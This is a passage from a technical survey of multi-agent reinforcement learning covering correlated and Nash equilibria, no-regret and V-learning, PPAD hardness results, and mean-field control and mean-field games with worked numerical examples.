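| **Agent 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent 1 goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two deterministic Nash equilibria, in which one agent swerves and the other goes straight. In the third equilibrium, each agent swerves with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, swerving earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 on average and going straight earns 7 × 2/3 = 4.67, so neither agent gains by changing strategy.

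In the best symmetric correlated equilibrium, the mediator never recommends a crash, because crashes earn nothing and do not make either agent more willing to obey. Let x be the probability that the mediator tells both agents to swerve, and y the probability of each outcome in which only one swerves, so x + 2y = 1. An agent told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An agent told to swerve obeys if 6x + 2y ≥ 7x, which means x ≤ 2y. Each agent's average reward, 6x + 9y, rises with x, so the best choice is x = ½ and y = ¼, which gives each agent 5.25.

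| Joint policy | Average reward per agent | Chance of a crash | Most an agent can gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always swerve | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Best symmetric correlated equilibrium | 5.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent play with the same marginals | 5.06 | 1/16 | 0.19 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4.67 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Public coin choosing who swerves | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The highest reward in the table, 6 per agent, comes from a product policy in which both agents swerve. The agents can earn this while acting independently, but the incentive to go straight stops them. If one organisation runs both agents and neither will defect, it can make both swerve and doesn't need a mediator. A mediator helps when the agents pursue their own rewards. It adds 0.58 per agent to the 4.67 of the mixed equilibrium, which is the best symmetric result that a public signal allows.

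The best correlated equilibrium has a total correlation of only 0.12 bits, and removing this correlation lowers each agent's expected payoff by 0.19. But the resulting product policy is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent could regain the 0.19 by always going straight. Agents that kept learning would therefore move away from it.

### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agents lose nothing by acting independently. Let u be agent 1's reward, so that agent 2 receives −u. Take any coarse correlated equilibrium σ with marginals σ₁ and σ₂, and let v be agent 1's average reward under it.

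1. Agent 1 cannot gain by committing to a fixed action, so no action earns it more than v against σ₂.
2. Agent 2 cannot gain either, so σ₁ earns agent 1 at least v against every action of agent 2.
3. Agent 1 can therefore guarantee v by playing σ₁ by itself, and agent 2 can hold agent 1 to v by playing σ₂ by itself.

The two marginals are minimax strategies, so each secures the best result its agent can guarantee, and their product is a Nash equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the mediator's distribution has uniform marginals, which give the familiar solution of playing uniformly at random. If σ satisfies the conditions only up to an error of ε, the exploitability of the product is at most 2ε.

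The argument extends to games with many steps, because a Markov game can be treated as a one-step game in which each agent's action is a complete policy. After training, each agent can draw one of its past policies at random, without telling its opponent which, and keep it for the whole episode. Averaging the past policies' action probabilities separately in each state is not equivalent, because the policies may reach that state at different rates.

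Learning can still fail, as in the example of Wen and colleagues with rewards xy and −xy. If both agents take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

x ← x + ηy, y ← y − ηx

and x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. The agents spiral away from the equilibrium at x = y = 0. With η = 0.1, their distance from it doubles about every 139 steps. A smaller step slows the spiral but never reverses it.

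A small change to the learning rule lets independent policies converge to the equilibrium. In optimistic gradient ascent, each agent replaces its latest gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one, to anticipate how the opponent's policy will change. With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium halves about every 137 steps. Each agent still uses only its own gradients and shares no randomness with the other.

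A weaker guarantee covers many more learning rules. If agents have low regret, their average policies approach the equilibrium, even if their current policies keep cycling. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) summarises the known rates. If regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds T, the average policies are within order 1/√T of a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. When both agents use optimistic updates, this improves to order (log T)/T. These guarantees don't cover the final policies, so anyone who deploys only those needs a method with a guarantee for them.

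### A team against an adversary

The zero-sum result does not hold with three agents. Suppose two teammates and an adversary each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if the teammates choose the same number and the adversary chooses the other.

If the teammates share a coin that the adversary cannot see, they can both play 0 on heads and 1 on tails, and they win half the time whatever the adversary does. If they instead randomise independently, playing 0 with probabilities p and q, they win with probability pq when the adversary plays 1 and (1 − p)(1 − q) when it plays 0. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most ¼. The most the team can guarantee is therefore ¼, which it gets by tossing separate fair coins.

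The gap widens with team size. By the same argument, if k teammates must all match, a shared coin still guarantees a win probability of ½, while separate randomisation guarantees only 1/2ᵏ, or about one in a thousand for ten teammates.

In a cooperative problem, the team could fix the coin at whichever value gave the higher return and then play without it. Here, if the team always played 0, the adversary would learn this and play 0 too. The coin must also be secret. If the adversary sees it, the team faces the original problem again after either outcome and can secure at most ¼. A random seed loaded into the teammates before deployment can serve as the coin if the adversary cannot obtain or infer it.

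Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller analysed games of this kind in 1997. They called the best outcome that teammates can guarantee without a shared signal the team-maxmin equilibrium, and showed that it is the Nash equilibrium with the highest reward for the team. The example has two other Nash equilibria, in which all three agents always play 0 or all three always play 1. The team never wins in either, but neither teammate can change that by switching alone. Exploitability is therefore zero at these two equilibria as well as at the team-maxmin equilibrium, where the team wins a quarter of its games.

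If the team uses the secret coin and the adversary plays at random, their joint policy is a correlated equilibrium in which the team wins half the time. Replacing that policy with the product of its marginals cuts the team's winning rate to a quarter. In a two-player zero-sum game, the same replacement would be harmless.

These losses occur only against an adversary that adapts to the team's policy. A scripted opponent is part of the environment, so a team that trains and plays against the same script has a deterministic product policy that is at least as good as any correlated one, given enough memory. High win rates in such a test are weak evidence of how a team of independent agents would do against a learning opponent.

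### What no-regret learners reach

Suppose agents play a one-step game for T rounds, and let πᵗ be the product policy they use in round t. Agent i's regret is what it would have gained by playing the best single action throughout:

regretᵢ = largest value over bᵢ of [sum over t of uᵢ(bᵢ, π₋ᵢᵗ)] − sum over t of uᵢ(πᵗ)

A joint policy can draw one round t uniformly at random and have every agent play its part of πᵗ. Agent i's average regret over the T rounds is the most it could gain by committing to a fixed action instead. So if every agent's average regret is at most ε, this joint policy is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. Simple learning rules with low regret can reach this kind of equilibrium without observing the other agents.

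Garrido-Merchán remarks that people often credit these learners with reaching correlated equilibria, which is a stronger claim. An agent needs low swap regret to reach those, meaning it would have earned little more by replacing every use of one action with another.

Each πᵗ is a product policy, but the mixture over rounds generally is not. Suppose two agents learning Chicken end up alternating, with agent 1 swerving in odd rounds and agent 2 in even ones. If both play their policies from the same randomly drawn round, each gets 4.5 on average. If they draw rounds separately, each swerves half the time, independently of the other, so a quarter of games end in a crash and the average reward falls to 3.75.

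If the policies stop changing during training, the mixture is close to a single product policy, and low regret then means that this policy is close to a Nash equilibrium. A designer can therefore check whether the policies have settled before deploying the last ones. They will not always settle. Garrido-Merchán notes impossibility results showing that no uncoupled learning rule, meaning one in which an agent's updates do not depend on the others' rewards, converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

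### V-learning and the common index

In a Markov game, an agent that changes its policy also changes which states the agents visit later, so low regret in each state does not guarantee low regret overall. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) describes how V-learning, a family of algorithms for this setting, deals with the problem in two phases. The agents first learn independently for T episodes with a simple rule and no shared randomness. They then use shared random bits to extract a coarse correlated equilibrium from the record of their policies.

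The algorithm of Yorulmaz and Basar, which also returns a mixture of past policies, shows how this can work:

1. All agents draw the same training round j and play the first step with the policies they had in that round.
2. For the next step, they draw another common round, from those up to j, and play its policies.
3. They continue in this way until the episode ends.

The output is a correlated policy, even though the agents learned separately. To run it, each agent must store its past policies and generate the same sequence of random indices as the others. A common random seed lets them do this without communicating during play. If the agents instead use their last policies or draw indices independently, they follow a different joint policy, which the theorem does not cover.

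With this shared randomness, finding equilibria takes fairly little computation. Yorulmaz and Basar prove that the error of their method's output shrinks as (log T)/T in general-sum Markov games, with a factor of (log A)² for agents with A actions. The best rate they cite for correlated equilibria has the same dependence on T but a factor of A^2.5. For 100 actions, these factors are about 21 and 100,000. Both guarantees assume idealised training. In Yorulmaz and Basar's, each agent has access to the exact expected reward and transition probabilities of each of its actions against the others' current policies.

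### Why product policies make equilibria hard to find

The conditions for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are linear in the probabilities σ(a), so a linear program can find such an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the reward table. A Nash equilibrium is much harder to find because σ must also be a product distribution, which is a nonlinear condition.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in the complexity class PPAD. The standard problem in this class is EndOfALine. Two circuits give the next and previous string for every string of m bits, which links the strings into lines. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. Another end must exist, but following the line to reach one may take up to 2ᵐ steps. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves either EndOfALine or the two-player Nash problem.

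Approximation helps only to a degree. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) describes a proof that, for some constant error, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a game with n actions per player takes time of roughly n^(log n), which matches the running time of the best known algorithm. With 1,000 actions and logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰.

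In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show that for any ε below 1, in games with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a fixed number of players for which it is similarly hard to find a product policy where no player can gain more than ε. The result holds even if a fixed share of the players may gain more. For two players, the best polynomial-time algorithm they cite achieves an ε of about 0.31.

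No-regret learning avoids this difficulty in one-step games because the learners' mixture need not be a product. Foster and colleagues prove that this approach fails in Markov games when the agents have no shared randomness. Unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can take the description of a two-player Markov game and produce a sequence of product policies, each depending only on the current state, that gives each agent low regret. A three-player version of the result covers policies that depend on the whole history, under a slightly stronger assumption.

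Independent learners always produce a sequence of product policies, so the result applies to them. It also applies to a central program that knows the whole game and controls every agent, provided its output is such a sequence. If the assumption is true, the policies V-learning plays during its independent phase therefore cannot guarantee low regret.

The proof starts from a one-step game whose Nash equilibrium is hard to find and builds a Markov game in which the agents play it repeatedly. Suppose the mixture of a short list of product policies is a coarse correlated equilibrium of the Markov game. The agents' actions are correlated only through which policy on the list is in use. An agent can gradually learn from its opponent's actions which policies predict them well, and then respond to the prediction. The mixture can remain an equilibrium despite this deviation only if the listed policies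 contain an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-step game, which a program can find quickly by searching the list.

The theorem does not apply to V-learning because its agents draw a new common index at every step. With T rounds of training and H steps, there can be as many as Tᴴ sequences of policies, so an agent that works out the index at one step learns little about the next. In practice, the theorem therefore distinguishes agents with a common seed from agents without one.

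Foster and colleagues also prove, without assumptions about complexity, that when agents must learn an unknown game by playing it, any algorithm that produces low-regret product policies needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of agents. In one-step games the number grows only polynomially.

### An independent algorithm for discounted games

The hardness results do not rule out slow algorithms. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives one in which agents do not observe each other's policies or rewards and share no random bits. Each agent uses an optimistic update of the kind that converges in the xy game. After every episode, the agent learns the value of each of its actions against the policies the others just played.

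The main difficulty is that changing a policy early in an episode changes which states come later, and so disturbs what the agents are learning there. The algorithm therefore uses a lower learning rate at early steps than at late ones. In a two-step game trained for 10,000 episodes, the learning rate is 0.005 times the base rate at the first step and 0.27 times at the second.

After T episodes of a game with H steps, the mixture of the policies played is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). In a one-step game, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 22 times as many episodes. Each further step multiplies this factor by ten, so a ten-step game takes about 22 billion times as many.

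Discounting limits the growth of the bound. With γ = 0.9 and per-step costs between 0 and 1, only the first 51 steps matter for an error of 0.1, however long the game lasts. The number of steps that matter grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so for a fixed γ the bound grows as a power of 1/ε whose exponent is logarithmic in 1/ε. This is slower than exponential growth, but for γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1 the bound still exceeds 10⁶⁶ episodes, which is far too many to run.

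In practice the algorithm may do better than its bound. Yorulmaz and colleagues ran it for 1,000 episodes on four small games, including a routing game and a public-goods game with three players, and the gap to a coarse correlated equilibrium shrank in all four. The gap also shrank in a version where agents estimate values from their own experience, which assumes that every state comes up reasonably often. The gap is measured for the mixture of all the policies played during training, so agents that deploy without a common index again have no guarantee.

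Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a coarse correlated equilibrium in the form of a mixture of polynomially many product policies if the required error shrinks as a suitable power of the game's size. This lower bound doesn't rule out finding rough equilibria in large games. For a fixed error such as 0.1, only a fixed number of steps matter, and with exact feedback the bound for their own algorithm grows polynomially with the number of agents, although with a very large exponent.

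### Whether the hardness assumption survives

The lower bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD. As Rubinstein states it, solving EndOfALine takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the size of the two circuits. The tilde allows the exponent to fall short of n by logarithmic factors. His result on approximate equilibria and that of Deng and colleagues rely on the same assumption.

The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a different problem, 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. It held that this takes time 2^(εn) for some constant ε above 0. In October 2026 algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

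2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than any power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues therefore argue that the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture, remains plausible and can support most of the earlier lower bounds with slightly smaller exponents.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the new algorithms do not directly contradict ETH for PPAD, because they save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent and the original statement already allows for such savings. This consistency is not evidence for the assumption. Before the refutation, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) described the assumption's plausibility as "far from clear", even for someone who accepted the ordinary hypothesis. The main support it mentions is that algorithms which can only query a PPAD problem as a black box need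 exponentially many queries.

The quasi-polynomial lower bounds, including that of Yorulmaz and colleagues, therefore rest on an assumption that is still open but has always been uncertain. The hardness results of Foster and colleagues for known games need only the weaker assumption that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute this assumption because they are far from polynomial time.

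## How mean-field methods replace the other agents

Replacing the other agents with an average makes sense when an agent only needs to know their overall behaviour. A driver, for example, needs to know how many cars are on the road but not who is in them. One of the two main approaches, the mean-action method, averages the actions of an agent's neighbours. The other, used in mean-field control and mean-field games, assumes an infinite population and tracks how the distribution of its states changes over time.

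### The mean-action method

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shrink the input to Q-learning. For an agent i with N neighbours, their method works as follows:

1. Write the agent's value as an average over its neighbours, so that each term involves only agent i and one neighbour k: Qᵢ(s, a) = average over k of qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aₖ).
2. Code each action as an indicator vector, which has a 1 for the chosen action and 0 elsewhere. The average of the neighbours' vectors is the mean action ā, which lists the fraction of neighbours who took each action.
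3. Replace every neighbour's action with ā, so that the value becomes qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā).
4. Learn this function by Q-learning, storing ā with each recorded step.
5. Choose actions with a softmax, which gives action aᵢ a probability proportional to exp(qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) / T), where T is the temperature.

The size of the input no longer depends on the number of neighbours. Yang and colleagues write the softmax with a minus sign, which would favour the worst actions if Q measures reward. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2025) restates it with the usual positive sign.

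The policy in step 5 depends on the mean action, which depends on the neighbours' policies, so each agent uses the mean action from the previous step. Given that information, the agents draw their actions independently, so the joint policy is still a product policy. Because of the delay, agents at a low temperature in the XOR game can keep switching actions at the same time until random exploration breaks the cycle.

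Yang and colleagues argue that the mean action settles at a unique point, but this depends on the temperature. In one of their examples, nine agents on a wrap-around grid each choose up or down. An agent's reward is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its four neighbours make the same choice. If a fraction x of the neighbours choose up, the softmax chooses up with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(8x − 4) / T))

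The mean action is stable when this probability equals x. For T above 2, the only solution is x = ½, where every agent acts at random. At T = 1 there are two more solutions, in which about 98 per cent of agents choose up or about 98 per cent choose down. The agents therefore coordinate only at temperatures where there is more than one solution.

Yang and colleagues' convergence theorem has the same difficulty. One step of the proof is stated for sufficiently low temperatures, but the argument for it requires a high temperature, and the theorem assumes that the temperature falls to zero. The theorem also assumes that every one-step game met in training has an equilibrium that is either best for all agents at once or a saddle point, where no agent loses if the others deviate. The game of Chicken has neither kind of equilibrium. Yang and colleagues report that the algorithm converged in practice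 without this condition.

### What the average keeps and what it loses

To justify step 3, Yang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which approximates qᵢ near ā by its value, slope and curvature there. Each neighbour's action equals ā plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so the slope terms cancel in the average and only the curvature terms Rₖ remain:

Qᵢ(s, a) = qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) + ½ × average over k of Rₖ

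If the slope of qᵢ changes at a rate of at most M, each remainder Rₖ lies between −2M and 2M, so the total error is at most M in absolute value. Yang and colleagues drop this error because they expect the remainders of similar neighbours to cancel.

The remainders may all have the same sign. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the learned value is x², where x is the fraction of neighbours playing 1. This is correct for a single neighbour, who contributes 0 or 1. If half of the neighbours play 1, the true average is ½, but x² gives ¼. Every remainder here is positive, so they do not cancel, and the error stays at ¼ however many neighbours there are.

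This error is avoidable, because with discrete actions a pairwise average is already an exact function of the action frequencies:

average over k of qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aₖ) = sum over actions b of ā(b) × qᵢ(s, aᵢ, b)

In the grid example, a match is worth 2 and a mismatch −2. If three of the four neighbours match, the formula gives ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1, which is the actual reward. The function qᵢ has meaning only at the indicator vectors, since no neighbour takes half an action. One can therefore make it linear between them, so the curvature and the remainder are zero. In the previous example, this means learning x instead of x².

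The real assumption is therefore the pairwise average in step 1, which rules out any effect that needs three or more agents. Suppose that agent i receives a reward of 1 if both of its neighbours push a door, and 0 otherwise. A pairwise average must give 0 when neither pushes and 0 when one does, so each neighbour's contribution is 0 and the average is also 0 when both push. In practice, a neural network that receives ā can learn the correct values, 0 when one of the two neighbours pushes and 1 when both do, because it need not be linear in ā.

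A network cannot recover which neighbour took which action from the mean action. Suppose an agent has two neighbours and only the left-hand one is strong enough to open a door. If one neighbour pushes, the fraction pushing is ½ whichever neighbour it is. The mean action also doesn't determine how many neighbours took each action unless the total number of neighbours is known. One neighbour pushing out of two gives the same mean action as two out of four, which matters in tasks where agents die or leave.

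Ma and colleagues argue that equal averaging hides which neighbours matter, so they give each neighbour a weight. They compare the agent's policy given the mean action with its policy given that neighbour's action instead, and a larger difference gives the neighbour a larger weight. The comparison uses only the neighbour's action, so two neighbours who take the same action always get the same weight. The weighted average is therefore still a function of the action frequencies, and it emphasises influential actions rather than influential agents.

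### The diamond-shaped organisation

He, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that the pairwise step can fail, using a model of a business. Each worker can act in its own interest, act in the group's interest or balance the two. Selfish actions bring a higher individual reward but damage the organisation's finances if too many workers choose them. The example has four workers in a diamond, each linked to two others but not to the worker opposite.

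The group reward depends on all four workers, and the best plan has one selfish worker, one balanced worker and two who act for the group, which earns 13. If we treat the group reward for each link as depending only on the two workers it joins, the best plans have either one selfish worker and three who act for the group, or two of each, and both earn 12. Giving each worker the mean action of its two neighbours also earns 12, because the equilibrium then has two selfish workers opposite each other.

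He and colleagues propose replacing the mean with a count of how many agents in the whole organisation took each action. This loses nothing when rewards, transitions and observations depend only on the counts. It also stays manageable, because 99 other agents with three actions have 5,050 possible counts, compared with about 10⁴⁷ joint actions. In their experiments, the methods that used counts always found the optimal policy. The value of the policies that the mean-action methods learned depended on whose actions entered the average:

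| Neighbours of each agent | 27 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every other agent | 3,180 (optimal) | 11,910 (optimal) |
| Circle | 2,700 | 9,960 |
| Lattice | 2,820 | 9,450 |
| Star | 1,740 | 6,120 |
| Tree | 1,620 | 6,000 |

The true reward was the same in every row. When the average included all the other agents, the mean action did as well as the counts, so the losses came from leaving out agents that affected the reward, not from averaging. A designer should therefore check which agents influence the reward before choosing a neighbourhood. The mean-action methods needed about 43 per cent fewer training episodes.

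### Experiments with the mean action

The experiments of Yang and colleagues mostly suit their method. In the Gaussian squeeze, each of N agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the reward depends only on their total and peaks when it is about 445. The mean action therefore contains all the relevant information, even though the reward is not a sum over pairs. With 100 agents, all the methods did well, but agents choosing at random would total 450 on average and earn about 98 per cent of the maximum. The cases with 500 and 1,000 agents are more informative, because random play earns almost nothing. Only the mean-action methods learned to solve them.

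They also trained 400 agents on the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet in which each spin earns a reward for agreeing with its neighbours. This reward is exactly pairwise, so step 1 holds. The learned behaviour closely matched a physical simulation, including the temperature at which the spins stop lining up.

In a battle between two armies of 64 agents, mean-action Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning. The actor-critic version, which trains a separate policy network, did far worse than independent Q-learning, so the mean action alone does not explain these results. Ma and colleagues report that mean-action Q-learning fails quickly when agents fight in larger armies than they trained in.

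### Mean-field control

The mean action describes what the neighbours do, but not what states they are in. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a difference from mean-field control and mean-field games, which are based on the distribution of states.

Carmona and Laurière use a running example about computer security. Each computer is either defended or undefended and either infected or susceptible, which gives four states. At each step it can request to switch between defended and undefended. Its chance of infection depends on its own state and on the fraction of computers in each state, and both protection and infection have costs. The computers are interchangeable, and in a large network each one has little influence on the others.

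A planner wants to minimise the average cost, so the problem is cooperative. For 100 computers, the full state has 4¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10⁶⁰. Mean-field control considers an infinite network instead and describes it by the population distribution μ, which consists of four fractions. The planner chooses one policy π for all the computers, and the distribution then changes according to

μ′(y) = sum over x of μ(x) × sum over a of π(a | x, μ) × P(y | x, a, μ)

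where P is the probability that a computer in state x moves to state y. The sequence of distributions over time is called the flow of the population. The planner must take into account that changing the policy also changes the flow.

This turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with a single decision-maker, the planner. Its state is μ, and its action sets the action probabilities for computers in each of the four states. Carmona and Laurière show that, under continuity and compactness conditions, the planner has an optimal policy that chooses these probabilities without randomizing. The planner announces the probabilities, and each computer draws its action independently.

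Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2023), in *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality*, note that a finite team's optimal policy may require agents in the same state to act differently, and they must then coordinate who does what. The five drones have this problem because exactly two of them must climb. In an infinite population, if each drone climbs with probability 0.4, exactly 40 per cent of them climb, so no one has to assign roles.

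### Mean-field games and the consistency condition

In a mean-field game, each agent pursues its own reward and is too small to affect the population. It therefore takes the flow as given. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity*, defines an equilibrium as a policy and a flow that satisfy two conditions:

- **Optimality:** the policy is a best response to the flow.
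- **Consistency:** the flow is the one that results when everyone uses the policy.

Suppose a large population of drivers must leave home in either the first or second hour, and let x be the share that leaves in the first. Drivers who leave in the first hour incur a penalty of x for congestion. Those who leave in the second incur a penalty of 1 − x for congestion plus ½ for arriving late.

If drivers expect x = ½, leaving in the first hour costs ½ and leaving in the second costs 1, so they all leave in the first hour, but then x is 1. If they expect x = 1, leaving in the second hour costs less, so they all wait, but then x is 0. If they expect x = ¾, both hours cost ¾ and any choice is a best response, but the expectation comes true only if three-quarters of them leave in the first hour. The equilibrium policy is therefore to leave in the first hour with probability ¾. The share of drivers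 still at home is then 1 at the start, ¼ after an hour and 0 after two.

One way to compute an equilibrium is to alternate between finding the best response to the current flow and finding the flow that response generates. In this example, that method jumps between x = 0 and x = 1 forever. Fictitious play, which responds to the average of all past flows, settles at x = ¾.

A planner who controlled all the drivers would also count the delay that each driver causes to the others. The average cost is x² + (1 − x)(3/2 − x), which is lowest at x = 5/8, where it is about 0.72. The cost at the selfish equilibrium is 0.75, so the price of anarchy is about 1.04. Applying mean-field control to selfish drivers, or a mean-field game to a cooperative fleet, would therefore give the wrong policy even with an infinite population.

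Laurière explains that, under suitable conditions, the equilibrium policy is also an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game with N players. In the example with N drivers, each driver makes up 1/N of the traffic. If each driver leaves in the first hour with probability ¾, a driver can save only 1/(8N) by deviating, or 0.0125 with ten drivers.

### Propagation of chaos

A result called propagation of chaos formally justifies treating agents as independent. The name comes from statistical physics, where "chaos" means that particles are independent. Suppose every agent follows a fixed policy and interacts with the others only through the population distribution. As the population grows, the agents' individual random draws average out and the distribution approaches a predictable flow. In the limit, each agent responds only to that flow and its own random draws, so the agents are independent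 of one another.

For example, let N agents each choose 0 or 1 with a fair coin. Each then chooses again, picking 1 with probability equal to the fraction that picked 1 the first time. A high fraction makes every agent more likely to pick 1, so any two agents' second choices are correlated. The correlation is 1/N, which is 0.1 for ten agents and 0.001 for a thousand.

The result applies to any fixed number of agents out of a growing population, but it doesn't mean that the population as a whole becomes independent. In this example, the total correlation of all N second choices approaches about 0.22 bits as N grows.

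In Carmona and Laurière's version, the N agents and their infinite-population counterparts use the same random draws. As N grows, each agent's state then converges to that of its counterpart at every fixed time. The average cost also converges if the cost is bounded and both the dynamics and the cost change continuously with the population distribution.

When the continuity condition fails, the infinite model can become less accurate as the number of agents grows. In the earlier task, where the reward is 1 only if exactly half of the agents play 0, a shared policy that plays 0 with probability ½ always gets the reward in the infinite model. In a finite population, its success rate falls as agents are added, to about 8 per cent with 100. If the reward fell gradually as the fraction moved away from ½, the infinite model would become more accurate as agents were added.

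Propagation of chaos also assumes that agents draw their actions independently. It shows that their interactions add little dependence, but it does not show that independent actions are best. For cooperative problems, one must also prove that a central controller who knew every agent's state could do little better. Bayraktar and colleagues use this benchmark and find that, when the dynamics and costs vary smoothly, the policy from the infinite model is nearly optimal for a large enough team, even though every agent uses the same policy and randomises separately.

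### Common noise

The averaging argument fails for random events that affect everyone at once. Carmona and Laurière distinguish idiosyncratic noise, which affects each agent separately, from common noise, such as a change in the intensity of attacks on all the computers in their example. A wave of attacks changes the whole population distribution however large the network is, so the flow is random and the agents are independent only given the common shocks. The same applies if the planner chooses a policy at random for the whole population, for instance to explore during training.

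A policy that cannot condition on a common shock may do much worse than one that can. Suppose a road can carry 20 per cent of drivers in bad weather and 80 per cent in good weather, and the two are equally likely. The cost is the expected squared gap between the share who drive and the road's capacity. If the drivers know the weather, they can drive with probability 0.2 when it is bad and 0.8 when it is good, and the cost approaches zero as their number grows. If they don't, their best policy is to drive with probability ½, and the cost is at least 0.09 however many drivers there are.

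If the weather is ignored, the informed drivers' choices are correlated. The correlation between any two drivers is 0.36, whatever the population size. The total correlation grows with the population and is about 27 bits for 100 drivers. Behaviour cloning without the weather as an input would put about half the drivers on the road every day, which almost never happens in the data.

Without common noise, the flow from a given starting point is predictable, so an agent's policy needs only the agent's own state and the time. With common noise, the policy usually needs the current population distribution as well. Carmona and Laurière prove that, in their model, a policy that uses an agent's state, the population distribution and the planner's random signal can do as well as one that remembers every past shock. Their shocks are independent from one step to the next and arrive after the agents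 have acted, so past shocks matter only through their effect on the agents' states. If a shock lasts for several steps, or affects the reward for the current action as the weather does, it must be part of the state the agents see.

Observing the whole population may be difficult. Bayraktar and colleagues show that the agents can instead estimate the distribution from the states of a small sample, and they bound the resulting loss in performance.

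A single influential agent can have the same effect as common noise. Laurière describes models with one major player, such as a large bank, and a population of small ones. The major player's random shocks do not average out, because everyone reacts to them, so the distribution of the small players depends on those shocks. A policy for the small players that does not account for the major player therefore omits a common cause of their behaviour.

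## Population size, horizon and symmetry needed for a mean-field model

A mean-field model replaces a finite population with an infinite one, so its predictions for N agents contain an error. The error depends on the number of agents, the number of steps over which they interact, how strongly their dynamics respond to the population distribution, and how similar the agents are. A large population does not guarantee a small error, because the dynamics can amplify a small random imbalance over many steps until it affects every agent.

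### Number of agents

Suppose a fleet of drones earns the most reward when 40 per cent of them are in the air, and the reward falls in proportion to the gap between the actual share and 40 per cent. If each drone is in the air with probability 0.4, independently of the others, a mean-field model with infinitely many drones predicts no gap. With 100 drones the average gap is about 3.9 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.39. The error is of order 1/√N, where N is the number of drones.

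Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2023), in *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same rate can hold for cooperative problems with many steps. The best discounted return that N agents can earn differs from the best return in the infinite model by an error of order

(√(number of states) + √(number of actions)) / √N

For the computer network of the previous section, which has four states and two actions, this is 0.34 with 100 computers and 0.034 with 10,000. These figures omit constants that depend on the rewards, the discount factor and the dynamics. If N agents use a policy that is optimal in the infinite model, they lose at most about twice this error. The theorem has four conditions:

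- The rewards have a fixed upper and lower limit.
- Rewards and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to changes in the population's distribution of states and actions.
- The agents' policy responds to the distribution of states in the same gradual way.
- The discount factor is small enough for how sensitive the dynamics and the policy are.

The agents may also share a global state, such as the weather, as long as they all observe it and their own next states are independent given the current situation. The error does not depend on how many values the global state can take, so this kind of common noise does not slow the convergence.

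Mondal and colleagues compare only policies that all agents share, so their theorem does not measure how much a team loses when it cannot assign roles. Assigning 40 of 100 drones to climb would remove the gap. In this example, the loss from sharing a policy is of order 1/√N, which agrees with Bayraktar and colleagues' finding that a large team loses little by sharing a policy when rewards and dynamics vary smoothly.

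### Horizon and discount factor

The condition on the discount factor is the hardest of the four to meet. Let L_P be the most that an agent's next-state probabilities can change per unit of change in the population's distribution, and let L_Q be the same quantity for the agents' policy. The condition is

γ × S < 1, where S = 1 + 2L_P + L_Q × (1 + L_P)

The gap between the real and predicted distributions can grow by a factor of S at each step, while discounting reduces its weight by a factor of γ. The resulting bound on the total error converges only if γS < 1.

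Suppose a computer's chance of infection at each step is 0.1 times the fraction of computers already infected, and the policy ignores this fraction. Then L_P is 0.1, S is 1.2, and the theorem applies only if γ is below 0.83. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, L_P would have to be below about 0.005. Few problems in which agents substantially influence one another's states meet this condition.

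A problem that violates the condition may still have an accurate mean-field model. Because the rewards are bounded, the error at any single step is bounded too, so the total still vanishes as N grows. It may do so more slowly than 1/√N, at a rate of order

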